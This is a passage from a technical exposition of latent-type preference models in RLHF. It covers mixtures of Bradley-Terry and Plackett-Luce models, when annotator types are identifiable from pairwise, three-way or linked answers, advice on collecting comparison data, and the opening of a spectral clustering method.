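# Algorithms with recovery guarantees for latent-type preference models in RLHF

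## The statistical model, the data and what recovery means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers take a model that already follows instructions, generate two or more responses to the same prompt, and ask a person, the annotator, which one is better. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. They then train the language model against that score. In this last step the language model goes by the name "policy", because it gives each response a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the training objective is

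$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy differs from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

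Both routes normally assume that every annotator answers from the same reward function, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey of the statistics involved, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Latent-type models instead assume that annotators fall into a few hidden groups, or types, each with its own reward function. The statistical problem is to infer the types from the answers, usually with no record of which type each annotator belongs to. A recovery guarantee is a theorem that an algorithm gets within a stated error of the true types, under stated conditions and with enough data. Several of these theorems are older than RLHF and come from work on recommendation and ranking, so applying them to language models requires some care.

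### Models of one person's choices

Nearly everything starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. The probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the difference of their rewards:

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The notation omits the prompt wherever it is fixed. When two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 0.5. When their rewards differ by about 2.2, the one with the higher reward is preferred with probability 0.9.

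The multinomial logit model extends this to picking one response out of a set $S$:

$$\Pr(a \text{ from } S) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_{b\in S} e^{r(b)}}.$$

The Plackett-Luce model extends it again, to full rankings, by repeating the choice: the person picks a favourite, sets it aside, picks a favourite from the rest, and so on. For three responses,

$$\Pr(a\succ b\succ c)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}+e^{r(c)}}\cdot\frac{e^{r(b)}}{e^{r(b)}+e^{r(c)}}.$$

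Equivalently, the person adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each reward and sorts the responses by the total. With two responses, all three models are the same.

This simplicity depends on an axiom. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that in a Plackett-Luce model the relative chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ cannot change when other options are added or removed. Critics have long found this too strict. A blue bus that duplicates a red bus should take riders mostly from the red bus, but under the axiom it takes the same proportion of riders from cars as from the red bus. The same concern applies when two responses to a prompt are nearly identical.

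Model names can also mislead. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) uses "multinomial logit" for the distribution over whole rankings, which is the Plackett-Luce model above. But it observes only pairwise comparisons, so its data come from a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

### Types, linked answers and symbols

Suppose there are $K$ types. Type $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the annotators and has reward function $r_k$. There are $N$ annotators, each giving $m$ answers about $n$ responses, of which $L$ pairs are up for comparison. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, write the data-generating process for RLHF in just this form: draw a type for the annotator once, then draw all $m$ answers from that type's model. The probability of one annotator's whole set of answers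 is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{answers } 1,\dots,m)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} \Pr\nolimits_k(\text{answer } j).$$

The sum sits outside the product, and that placement matters a great deal. Answers known to come from the same annotator are linked answers. Strip the annotator labels off and all that remains is the pooled probability,

$$\Pr(a\succ b)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(a)-r_k(b)\big),$$

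which is the usual formula for a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Mixtures of the other two models follow by putting their formulas in place of $\sigma$.

The model assumes that, given an annotator's type, their answers are independent of one another, so two people of the same type differ only by noise. It also assumes that the prompts an annotator sees do not depend on their type. Chidambaram and colleagues justify this second assumption by random assignment of prompts, which is reasonable for a paid labelling job. It would fail where people write their own prompts, because the topic then carries information about the person. Chidambaram and colleagues also acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum and that discrete types are an approximation.

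Latent types capture more than unequal reliability, because annotators of different types can disagree about which response is better. A common alternative in the RLHF literature, which Liu and colleagues review, gives all annotators one reward function $r$ and each annotator $i$ a multiplier $\beta_i$, so that annotator $i$ chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_i(r(a)-r(b)))$. If the multipliers are positive, annotators can differ in how noisy their choices are, but they all agree on which response is better.

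For pairwise data it helps to summarize each type by its outcome vector $P_k$. Code an answer $+1$ if the first response of the pair wins and $-1$ if the second does. Entry $\ell$ of $P_k$ is the expected answer on pair $\ell$:

$$P_{k\ell}=2\Pr\nolimits_k(\text{first wins on pair } \ell)-1 .$$

The reward difference on that pair equals $\log\frac{1+P_{k\ell}}{1-P_{k\ell}}$, so knowing $P_{k\ell}$ is equivalent to knowing the difference. Oh and Shah use the same vectors with the opposite sign, so $+1$ means the second item won.

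Papers on this topic use conflicting notation. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) uses $K$ for the number of people in each group, while *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) uses $k$ for the number of types and $m$ for the number of alternatives. All results below use the symbols in the second column, whatever the original paper used.

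| Quantity | Symbol | Oh and Shah | Wu and colleagues | Chidambaram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types | $K$ | $r$ | $r$ | $K$ |
| Share of a type | $q_k$ | $q_a$ | equal, $1/r$ | $\eta_k$ |
| Annotators | $N$ | size of $\mathcal{S}$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Answers per annotator | $m$ | $\ell$ | random | $m$ |
| Responses | $n$ | $n$ | $m$ | $n$ (again) |
| Compared pairs | $L$ | $N$ | all $m(m-1)/2$ | not fixed |

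### A running example

For example, one prompt might have seven responses, $y_1$ to $y_7$. Annotators compare only neighbouring responses ($y_1$ with $y_2$, $y_2$ with $y_3$, and so on), which gives a chain of six pairs. The responses get less accurate at each step from $y_1$ to $y_4$, with no change in tone, and ruder at each step from $y_4$ to $y_7$, with no change in accuracy. Half the annotators care only about accuracy (type 1) and half only about tone (type 2), so $K=2$ and $q_1=q_2=0.5$.

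Type 1 picks the first response with probability 0.9 on pairs 1 to 3 and with probability 0.5 on pairs 4 to 6. Type 2 does the reverse. The outcome vectors are

$$P_1=(0.8,\,0.8,\,0.8,\,0,\,0,\,0),\qquad P_2=(0,\,0,\,0,\,0.8,\,0.8,\,0.8).$$

No reliability multiplier could produce this pair of vectors. If type 1 is indifferent on pair 4 because the shared reward difference is zero, type 2 must be indifferent too.

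Now pool the answers. On every pair the first response wins with probability $0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.5=0.7$. One Bradley-Terry model reproduces this exactly, with a reward that falls by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ at each step down the chain. Setting $y_7$ to zero gives these rewards:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | $y_5$ | $y_6$ | $y_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6.59 | 4.39 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
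| Type 2 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 4.39 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Pooled fit | 5.08 | 4.24 | 3.39 | 2.54 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0 |

The pooled fit is perfect on all six pairs and describes nobody, since no annotator picks the first response with probability 0.7 on anything.

That perfect fit owes nothing to luck with the numbers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can represent pooled preferences exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

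$$\frac{\Pr(a\succ b)}{\Pr(b\succ a)}=\frac{h(a)}{h(b)}$$

on every compared pair. Along a chain such an $h$ always exists, provided no pair is unanimous: set $h(y_7)=1$ and multiply the odds back up the chain one link at a time. Counting parameters gives the same answer. Seven responses leave a Bradley-Terry model six free reward differences, and there are six pairs to match.

The pooled fit goes wrong on pairs that nobody compared, such as $y_1$ and $y_4$. Type 1 would almost always choose $y_1$ and type 2 would choose either with equal probability, so the true pooled probability of choosing $y_1$ is about 0.75, but the pooled fit predicts 0.93. The chain design hides this misfit. If annotators had also compared $y_1$ with $y_3$, no single Bradley-Terry model could have matched the data, because the two reward differences of 0.85 imply a probability of 0.84 and the mixture gives 0.74. *Direct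 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves the general result that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not equivalent to any single Bradley-Terry model.

### What stays undetermined with any amount of data

Calling the accuracy group "type 1" was arbitrary, since swapping the two labels, along with their shares and rewards, leaves every probability above unchanged. With $K$ types there are $K!$ such relabellings, so theorems measure error under the matching of estimated types to true types that makes the error smallest. In practice, types also need to be matched across runs before their estimates are averaged. If two runs both recover the types exactly but number them differently, the average of their "type 1" vectors is $(0.4,0.4,0.4,0.4,0.4,0.4)$, which is the pooled vector again.

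A second ambiguity is that adding a constant to all of a type's rewards has no observable effect, because only reward differences enter the model. The constant is usually fixed by making the rewards sum to zero or by setting one response's reward to zero, as in the table. The constant also cancels in the training objective for a single type, so it has no effect there.

The constant does matter once types are combined, because it can differ from type to type and from prompt to prompt, as Shirali and colleagues observe. The table gives $y_4$ a reward of 6.59 for type 2 and 0 for type 1, but this does not mean that type 2 is happier with $y_4$. Setting $y_1$ to zero instead would have given $y_4$ a reward of 0 for type 2 and $-6.59$ for type 1. A policy chosen to raise the reward of the worst-off type would thus depend on an arbitrary choice of constants. A weighted average of the types' rewards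 avoids the problem, since the constants then shift every response equally. So does regret, the reward a type loses relative to the policy that would be best for it, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

The multiplier $\beta_i$ above enters the model only through its product with the reward difference, so comparisons alone cannot separate the two. If one type's differences are double another's, its members may care twice as much or may answer more consistently.

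### Four goals

"Recovering the preferences" can mean at least four things. Liu and colleagues consider choosing among such targets the central statistical challenge here, a bigger one than fitting a richer model, and much confusion in comparing algorithms comes from not making that choice.

The least demanding goal is to predict pooled choices, meaning how often a random annotator will prefer $a$ to $b$. This doesn't require types as long as a single model can represent the pooled probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry fit then converges to those probabilities, though only on the pairs that annotators compare. If no single Bradley-Terry model can represent them, the fit converges to the closest one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example, predicting 0.7 for each of the six comparisons meets this goal.

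Recovering shares and reward parameters means estimating the $q_k$ and the $r_k$ themselves. Oh and Shah's algorithm aims to do this by first estimating the outcome vectors and then converting each one to rewards. Their theorem bounds the error in each share and the relative error in each type's weights (the exponentials $e^{r_k}$). In the example, a successful algorithm would report two equal groups and the first two rows of the reward table.

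A personalized system needs to assign individual annotators to types. Wu and colleagues want a reward vector for each person, and they describe Oh and Shah's task as a different problem. They count the people misplaced after the best relabelling of the groups, and they guarantee that, under certain conditions, the misplaced fraction of each group is at most $1/\log N$. Good assignments lead to good rewards, since one can fit a Bradley-Terry model to each group, and Wu and colleagues prove that a few misplaced members have little effect on that fit. But good rewards don't guarantee good assignments, because even when both types are known perfectly, a handful of noisy answers may not be enough to tell which one a given annotator belongs to.

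Another goal is to train a good policy, which is the purpose of RLHF. Chidambaram and colleagues train one policy per type and then combine them into a single policy that keeps the largest regret of any type small. Shirali and colleagues want one policy for everybody and argue for maximizing the average reward across types. This average contains less information than the full set of types, so it might be easier to learn, but a pooled fit does not recover it. In the example, the average reward falls by $\log 3\approx 1.10$ at each step of the chain, while the pooled reward falls by only 0.85, because pooling averages the types' choice probabilities rather than their rewards. Both rewards rank the seven responses in the same order here, but in general they may not.

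### Annotators and answers are separate budgets

A dataset of 60,000 comparisons could come from 60,000 people answering once each or from 10,000 people answering six times each. The difference is minor for pooled frequencies, but it can determine whether the types can be recovered. With $m=1$, the product in the mixture formula has a single factor, so the probability equals the pooled one. In the running example, even infinitely many annotators would then yield only the six pooled frequencies, all equal to 0.7.

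Two answers linked to the same annotator contain more information. An annotator picks the first response on both pair 1 and pair 2 with probability $0.5\times 0.81+0.5\times 0.25=0.53$. For pairs 1 and 4, the probability is 0.45. If the two answers came from different annotators, it would be $0.7\times0.7=0.49$ in both cases. The two types therefore show up in the data as a joint probability above 0.49 within a block of pairs and below 0.49 across blocks.

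*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives an exact version of this for the case where an annotator answers the same question twice. The covariance of the two answers equals the variance between types of the expected answer, and also equals twice the gap between how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator's two answers disagree. On pair 1 these rates are 42% and 34%. Doubling the gap of 0.08 gives 0.16, which is the variance of an expected answer that is 0.8 for half the annotators and 0 for the rest. The identity holds when the two answers are independent given the type, so an annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it would inflate the estimate.

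More annotators improve the estimate of what the types are, but don't help determine which type any one annotator belongs to. Suppose both outcome vectors are known exactly and an annotator has answered each of the six pairs once. Let $A$ be the number of first responses picked on pairs 1 to 3 and $B$ the number on pairs 4 to 6. The odds in favour of type 1 are $9^{A-B}$. If someone picks the first response every time, the odds are 1, so their answers don't indicate their type. The best possible rule assigns 30% of annotators to the wrong type after one answer, 14% after six and just under 6% after twelve, whatever $N$ is.

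At the other extreme, when $m$ is large enough, types are in principle unnecessary. Chidambaram and colleagues note that with enough varied comparisons from one person, one can solve for that person's reward parameters directly. However, this requires at least as many comparisons as parameters, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 dimensions for the response representation of LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model. The calculation also assumes the choice probability for each pair is known, while a single yes-or-no answer gives only a very rough estimate of it.

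Between the extremes, more answers per annotator can make up for fewer annotators. In an illustration with two equally common types, Oh and Shah's bound on the number of annotators grows roughly as $L^3\log n$ when each gives a small fixed number of answers, and as $L^2\log n$ when each answers a number of questions proportional to $L$. The total number of answers, $N\times m$, grows at the same rate in both cases. So once annotators give enough linked answers for the method to run, this particular guarantee depends on the total number of answers, and someone planning a dataset for it could choose whichever is less expensive, more people or longer sessions.

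## Deciding whether the data can reveal the types

If two different populations would give the same answers, neither more annotators nor longer sessions will help distinguish them. So identifiability has to be settled before anyone picks an estimator. A mixture is identifiable if no other set of types and shares, apart from a relabelling, gives the same distribution of observed data. This definition assumes unlimited data, so no algorithm can get around a negative result, but recovering an identifiable mixture may still take an enormous amount of data. Liu and colleagues list identification from sparse and conflicting comparisons as an open question for RLHF. Whether a mixture is identifiable depends largely on what each annotator supplies.

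### One binary answer per annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues study this case with linear rewards. Each response to a prompt has a known vector of features, such as scores for relevance and style, and an annotator's reward is $b\cdot\psi$, where $\psi$ is the feature vector and $b$ holds that annotator's weights. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the feature vectors of two responses. Now suppose half the annotators have weights $b$ and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, $-b$. On any pair, the pooled probability of choosing the first response is

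$$\tfrac12\sigma(b\cdot\Delta)+\tfrac12\sigma(-b\cdot\Delta)=\tfrac12\sigma(b\cdot\Delta)+\tfrac12\big(1-\sigma(b\cdot\Delta)\big)=\tfrac12 .$$

The weights have dropped out, so the data would look the same if $b$ were twice as long, pointed in another direction, or were zero, with everyone choosing at random. Comparing more pairs doesn't help, because every pair gives a probability of 0.5.

In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) seem to prove the opposite. They also allow only one binary answer per annotator, but they assume that there are exactly two types, that each type can have any reward for each of $n$ responses, and that the annotators together compare every pair. With at least five responses, such a mixture is generically identifiable, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. Counting unknowns makes the number five plausible.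 Each type has $n-1$ free reward differences, and the split between the types adds one more unknown, while the data supply $n(n-1)/2$ pooled frequencies. Four responses give seven unknowns and six frequencies, and five give nine unknowns and ten frequencies.

A system of polynomial equations can have several solutions even when it has more equations than unknowns. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the problem as a polynomial system and used the algebra program Magma to check one mixture over five responses, in which one type has a share of 0.3. The system has exactly two solutions, the true mixture and the same mixture with the type labels swapped. They also prove that the number of solutions in one well-behaved case is the same in almost every case. Each additional response adds equations that are linear in its two new weights, so the result extends to more than five responses.

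The theorem treats the shares as unknown, and its proof places every mixture with a share of exactly 0.5 in the excluded set. A companion result for known shares covers only 0.7 and 0.3, although the same computer check could be run for other values. The theorem doesn't cover the running example, both because its shares are equal and because its annotators compare only six of the 21 possible pairs. The example might still be identifiable if annotators compared all 21 pairs, but the theorem doesn't show this.

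The two results are compatible because they use different standards. Chidambaram and colleagues require recovery to work for every distribution of $b$, so a single population where it fails is enough to rule it out. Zhang and colleagues allow failures as long as the populations that cause them have measure zero. Their own example of a failure, in an appendix, is a pair of equal and opposed groups.

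A short calculation shows how far the problem extends. Near zero, the logistic function expands as

$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{z}{4}-\tfrac{z^3}{48}+\tfrac{z^5}{480}-\cdots$$

with no even powers beyond the constant. Pooled binary answers therefore depend on the population's average of $b\cdot\Delta$, of $(b\cdot\Delta)^3$ and so on, but never on the average of $(b\cdot\Delta)^2$. Equal and opposed groups make all the odd averages zero. For a population with finitely many types and features that vary freely, the odd averages are enough to determine everything unless some type has an exact opposite, or is indifferent to every feature and so is its own opposite. Unequal shares don't rescue an opposed pair in this wider setting. If 30% of annotators have weights $b$ and 20% have $-b$, then 20% on each side cancel, and any other opposed pair of that size could take their place.

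Exact opposition is a contrived case. Two groups that both want correct code are not exactly opposed, even if they disagree about tone. Near-opposition is a more realistic worry, because the fact that exact opposition has measure zero does not rule it out. Suppose two opposed groups have shares of 51% and 49%, and each picks its favourite from a pair with probability 0.9. The pooled probability is 0.508. Distinguishing that from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 16,000 answers on that one pair, and even then the analyst knows almost nothing about $b$. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial amount of data and computation is enough, and what happens with more than two types.

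### One choice among three responses

Econometricians met this problem long before RLHF. In their "random coefficients logit" model, each person has their own weights $b$, drawn from a distribution $f$, and picks one option from a set by the multinomial logit formula. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that $f$ is identifiable without assuming any particular shape for it. One choice per person is enough. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it has four conditions:

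1. The absolute moments $m_l=\int \lVert b\rVert^l f(b)\,db$ are finite and satisfy Carleman's condition, $\sum_{l\ge1} m_l^{-1/l}=\infty$.
2. The feature vectors of the options range over an open set that contains zero.
3. The weights $b$ are independent of the features.
4. Each person chooses from at least three options.

Carleman's condition limits how fast the moments can grow, which ensures that no two distributions share all of them. Any distribution over finitely many types meets it, as does any normal distribution, but a log-normal distribution does not. Independence requires that neither the prompts nor the responses an annotator sees depend on their type, so assigning prompts at random is not enough by itself.

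The second condition is the hardest to meet with text. Fox and colleagues stress that they need only local variation in the features, whereas related work required features that take very large values. But local variation still requires sets of nearly identical options that differ by small amounts in every direction. Sentences don't vary continuously, and a fixed list of seven responses provides far too little variation. The features must also be known, and the rewards must be linear in them. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the extension to more general reward models as an open problem.

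A third option helps because it brings back the even powers. If two options have reward zero and the third has reward $z$, a person picks the third with probability $e^z/(e^z+2)$. At $z=0$ the second derivative of this probability is $2/27$, whereas with two options it is zero, so the average of $(b\cdot\Delta)^2$ now affects the data. For two opposed groups with $z=2.2$ and $z=-2.2$, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.05, which average to 0.44. The average would be 0.33 if $b$ were zero and 0.49 if $b$ were twice as long.

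Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites with a share of 30% each. Every annotator made a single choice, from either two or three statements, and the researchers then ran EM-DPO, their expectation-maximization version of DPO. The accuracy of the best resulting model for each personality was:

| Personality | Binary choices | Three-way choices | Training on true labels |
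|---|---|---|---|
| First opposed type (30%) | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Second opposed type (30%) | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Remaining type (40%) | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy only for the opposed types, as the algebra predicts. The gain was small compared with the remaining gap to training on true labels, so the types were identifiable but still far from recovered. The experiment also did not test two linked binary answers per annotator, so it can't show that the third option was the only remedy.

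### Several binary answers from the same annotator

Linked answers reveal the two types of the running example, which the pooled frequencies hide. A convenient measure of the link is the product of two answers from the same annotator, coded $+1$ or $-1$ as before. For two pairs in the same block, such as pairs 1 and 2, the product averages

$$0.5\times(0.8\times0.8)+0.5\times(0\times0)=0.32 .$$

If all annotators were alike, each with an expected answer of 0.4 on every pair, the product of an annotator's answers to two pairs would average $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. With the types, the product averages 0 for two pairs in different blocks, such as pairs 1 and 4, because each type has an expected answer of 0 on one of them.

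Oh and Shah collect these averages in a matrix, $M_2=\sum_k q_k P_kP_k^{\top}$. In this example, it has two blocks filled with 0.32 and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is two, the number of types. Answers to different pairs give every entry except those on the diagonal, which can't be found this way because an answer multiplied by itself is always 1.

In this example, two linked answers still don't fully determine the population. The table compares the true population with another whose shares are 60% and 40%.

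| | True population (50/50) | Alternative (60/40) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, expected answer on pairs 1–3 and on pairs 4–6 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.07 |
| Type 2, expected answer on pairs 1–3 and on pairs 4–6 | 0 and 0.80 | −0.09 and 0.89 |
| Average answer on any pair | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average product, two pairs in one block | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average product, two pairs in different blocks | 0 | 0 |
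| Average product of all three answers, pairs 1–3 | 0.256 | 0.230 |
| Average product of all three answers, pairs 4–6 | 0.256 | 0.282 |

With two answers per annotator, the populations produce identical data, however many annotators take part. A third answer from each annotator separates them. If the shares are already known to be equal, two answers are enough, because the average answers determine the midpoint of the two outcome vectors and the products of each annotator's answers determine the difference between them, up to a swap of labels.

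Linking each person's answers also makes the opposed groups detectable. Suppose one group has an expected answer of 0.8 on each of two pairs and the other has $-0.8$. The product of a person's two answers then averages 0.64 in both groups, but it would average 0 if everyone answered by tossing a coin.

Beyond the running example, two linked binary answers per annotator identify the population as fully as one three-way choice if the first three conditions of the theorem of Fox and colleagues hold. The probability that an annotator picks the first response on two pairs is the population average of $\sigma(b\cdot\Delta_1)\,\sigma(b\cdot\Delta_2)$. Multiplying the expansions of the two factors produces the term $(b\cdot\Delta_1)(b\cdot\Delta_2)/16$ along with higher terms of even order. Single answers give all the odd moments of $b$ and two linked answers give all the even ones, and under Carleman's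 condition the moments determine $f$. The 60/40 alternative doesn't contradict this, because the running example has six fixed pairs and no features that vary.

Another experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues used linked binary answers. They simulated 1,500 people from four countries, each answering 32 opinion questions, and ran EM-DPO on the answers. Accuracy by country ranged from 71.0% to 76.7%, compared with 70.3% to 77.9% for models trained with the true country labels. Ordinary DPO, which ignores types, reached 68.1% to 75.4%, so accounting for types could improve accuracy only a little on this task. Still, nothing in the results suggests that binary answers were an obstacle.

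### Four responses that three-way data cannot separate

Three-way choices can also fail to distinguish populations, as Oh and Shah illustrate with four items and no noise. In one population, half the people rank the items $a>b>c>d$ and half rank them $b>a>d>c$. In the other, half rank them $b>a>c>d$ and half rank them $a>b>d>c$. If we look only at $a$, $b$ and $c$, half the people in each population rank them $a>b>c$ and half rank them $b>a>c$. The populations also match on the other three sets of three items, so even a complete ranking of three items from each person isn't enough to tell them apart.

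Since there is no noise, two binary answers from one annotator, one about $\{a,b\}$ and one about $\{c,d\}$, are enough to distinguish the two populations. Everyone who prefers $a$ to $b$ also prefers $c$ to $d$ in the first population, but prefers $d$ to $c$ in the second.

Three-way choices are powerful because they link comparisons made by the same person. Someone who chooses $a$ from $\{a,b,c\}$ prefers $a$ to both $b$ and $c$. But a three-way choice links only comparisons that share an item. In this example, the informative link is between two pairs with no item in common, so no set of three items contains both pairs. A ranking of all four items would include both comparisons.

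Zhang and colleagues prove that two-type mixtures are generically identifiable from three-way choices among at least four items. This example doesn't contradict their result because it has equal shares and its noiseless strict orders correspond to infinite reward differences, which their model excludes. Longer lists don't always make the types identifiable either. Oh and Shah cite an earlier result that comparisons of about $\log n$ items at a time can't distinguish some mixtures of at most $n/2$ types over $n$ items. Identifying Plackett-Luce mixtures generally requires longer rankings as the number of types grows.

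### When three-way choices are necessary

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, generalizes the opposed-groups result to all cases where annotators have different types, stating that rankings of three or more responses are "necessary for identification". Chidambaram and colleagues similarly claim that binary comparisons are not enough, even with infinitely many users, if each user gives finitely many answers. Their proof supports a narrower claim because it uses only the pooled probability on each pair. It applies when each annotator answers once or when the data has no annotator identifiers.

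In that setting, if binary comparison is the only alternative, three-way choices are necessary for a guarantee that covers every population, including opposed groups, but not for one that allows exceptions, as the two-type theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows. Three-way choices are no longer necessary when each annotator's answers are linked. Two binary answers per annotator are enough when known features vary freely. With fixed pairs, three answers suffice if there are enough pairs and the types' outcome vectors are linearly independent, a condition that Oh and Shah also impose for their algorithm. Two opposed groups violate that condition because one outcome vector is the negative of the other. They are still identifiable from three linked answers if the analyst knows that there are two types, but Oh and Shah's guarantee does not apply to them.

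All of this concerns the population. Recovering one person's reward vector $b$ is a separate problem, and pessimism about doing so from finitely many answers is justified. Solving for $b$ takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, and a few noisy answers may not reveal even the type of someone from a fully known population. Both obstacles remain when each person makes a single three-way choice.

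### Stable disagreement, noise and forced choices

So far we have assumed that every answer expresses a real preference, with some noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes this, arguing that some answers reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on context, and some come from people who had no preference but had to choose. If a latent-type model is fitted to such answers, the types it recovers could reflect the effects of the interface rather than differences between people.

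Saravanan and colleagues work out which of these possibilities the data can separate. In their model an annotator's underlying response to a question is "first", "second" or "neither", where "neither" covers ties, refusals and responses the person can't compare. An interface that forces a choice turns "neither" into a fair coin toss. Three quantities then describe each question:

- $\mu$, the average answer on the scale from $-1$ to $+1$;
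- $\tau$, the variance between types of the expected answer, which measures stable disagreement;
- $\alpha$, the proportion of "neither" responses.

Anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$. Any $\alpha$ up to $1-|\mu|$ fits the data, together with any $\tau$ from 0 to $1-\alpha-\mu^2$. An even split could come from identical people answering at random ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$), from two groups with firm, opposite preferences ($\tau=1$, $\alpha=0$), or from universal indifference ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=1$). Any test that uses these data to distinguish two such populations has an error probability of at least one half for one of them.

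Asking the same annotator the same question twice identifies $\tau$, by the covariance identity that gave 0.16 for pair 1 of the running example. The two linked answers also supply the diagonal of $M_2$, which answers to different questions leave blank. But repeats don't show why type 2 chooses at random on pair 1. Its members may waver between real preferences, or they may see no difference in tone and pick arbitrarily, in which case $\alpha$ is 0.5. Letting annotators abstain identifies $\alpha$ but not $\tau$, so a complete description needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain.

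Saravanan and colleagues give a decision rule for each question: ask for more information if $\alpha$ exceeds its threshold, personalize if $\tau$ exceeds its own, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. By their theorem, when $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are both at least 0.13 from their thresholds, about 36,000 anonymous answers, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with abstention allowed are enough to make the right decision on one question with 95% confidence. Their simulations used the same gap but only 512 anonymous answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds, and combining the data still reliably gave the right decisions. The bound is evidently very loose and would be a poor basis for deciding how much data to collect.

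Those simulations used data generated from the model itself, so they don't test whether real annotators answer a repeated question independently or whether an abstention button changes how people answer. A large $\tau$ doesn't prove that annotators have different values, since they may just have read the instructions differently. It also doesn't indicate how many types there are.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's reward as normally distributed. Comparisons alone cannot identify both the mean and the variance, so the method also collects two yes-or-no labels for each response, on whether its reward exceeds a lower threshold and whether it exceeds a higher one. The proportions of yes labels at the two thresholds are enough to solve for the two unknowns, and the paper proves that the mean and variance functions are then identifiable. But a large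 variance could come from two sharply divided types or from a smooth spread of opinion, so this method measures disagreement without sorting people into groups.

### Collecting comparisons with types in mind

The easiest precaution is to keep an annotator identifier with every answer. A random code is enough, without a name or demographic information. Once the codes are deleted, no later analysis can restore the links between an annotator's answers. Identifiers can help even if nobody plans to estimate types. Shirali and colleagues show that one can't in general find the policy with the highest average reward across types from anonymous comparisons, but that minimal information about annotators allows an approximate improvement on DPO.

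Each annotator should answer at least three different questions, and preferably more, since three is the minimum for identifying the types in the running example. The questions in one session should test different qualities, because an annotator who compares responses only on accuracy reveals nothing about how views on accuracy and tone are related. Annotators also need overlapping sets of questions, so that many people answer each combination. Six pairs produce 15 combinations of two and 20 combinations of three, which random assignment can cover easily, but with thousands of pairs, annotators would need to share a smaller set. Randomly assigning both prompts and responses also helps ensure that neither depends on the annotator's type.

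When a product can collect only one answer per person, for instance because its visitors don't have accounts, it makes sense to show three responses and ask for the best one.

Repeats and abstentions are worth collecting on a small random subset of questions. The repeat should come late enough that the annotator is unlikely to remember the first answer. It should also show the two responses in the opposite order, so that a habit of clicking on the left isn't mistaken for a stable preference.

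## Spectral methods: grouping annotators and finding the reward subspace

When every answer carries an annotator identifier, an obvious way to find types is to group annotators who answer alike. Spectral methods arrange the answers in a matrix and compute its leading singular vectors or eigenvectors, the directions along which the matrix varies most. If there are only a few types, the differences between them lie along a few directions, while noise spreads over all directions, so discarding the weak ones removes most of the noise and little of the signal. The computation is fast and needs no starting guess, but its guarantees assume either that each annotator answers a great many questions or that the features of the responses follow a convenient distribution.

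### Grouping annotators by net wins

Wu and colleagues study annotators who all compare pairs from one list of $n$ responses. Each annotator answers a random selection of the pairs, $m$ on average, and each type has $N/K$ members. The algorithm divides the comparisons at random into two subsamples and then takes four steps:

1. For each annotator and each response, count wins minus losses in the first subsample and divide by $\sqrt n$. These $n$ numbers are the annotator's net-win vector.
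2. Stack the vectors into an $N\times n$ matrix, compute its singular value decomposition and keep only the $K$ largest singular values. Without noise, all members of a type would have the same row, so the matrix would have rank at most $K$.
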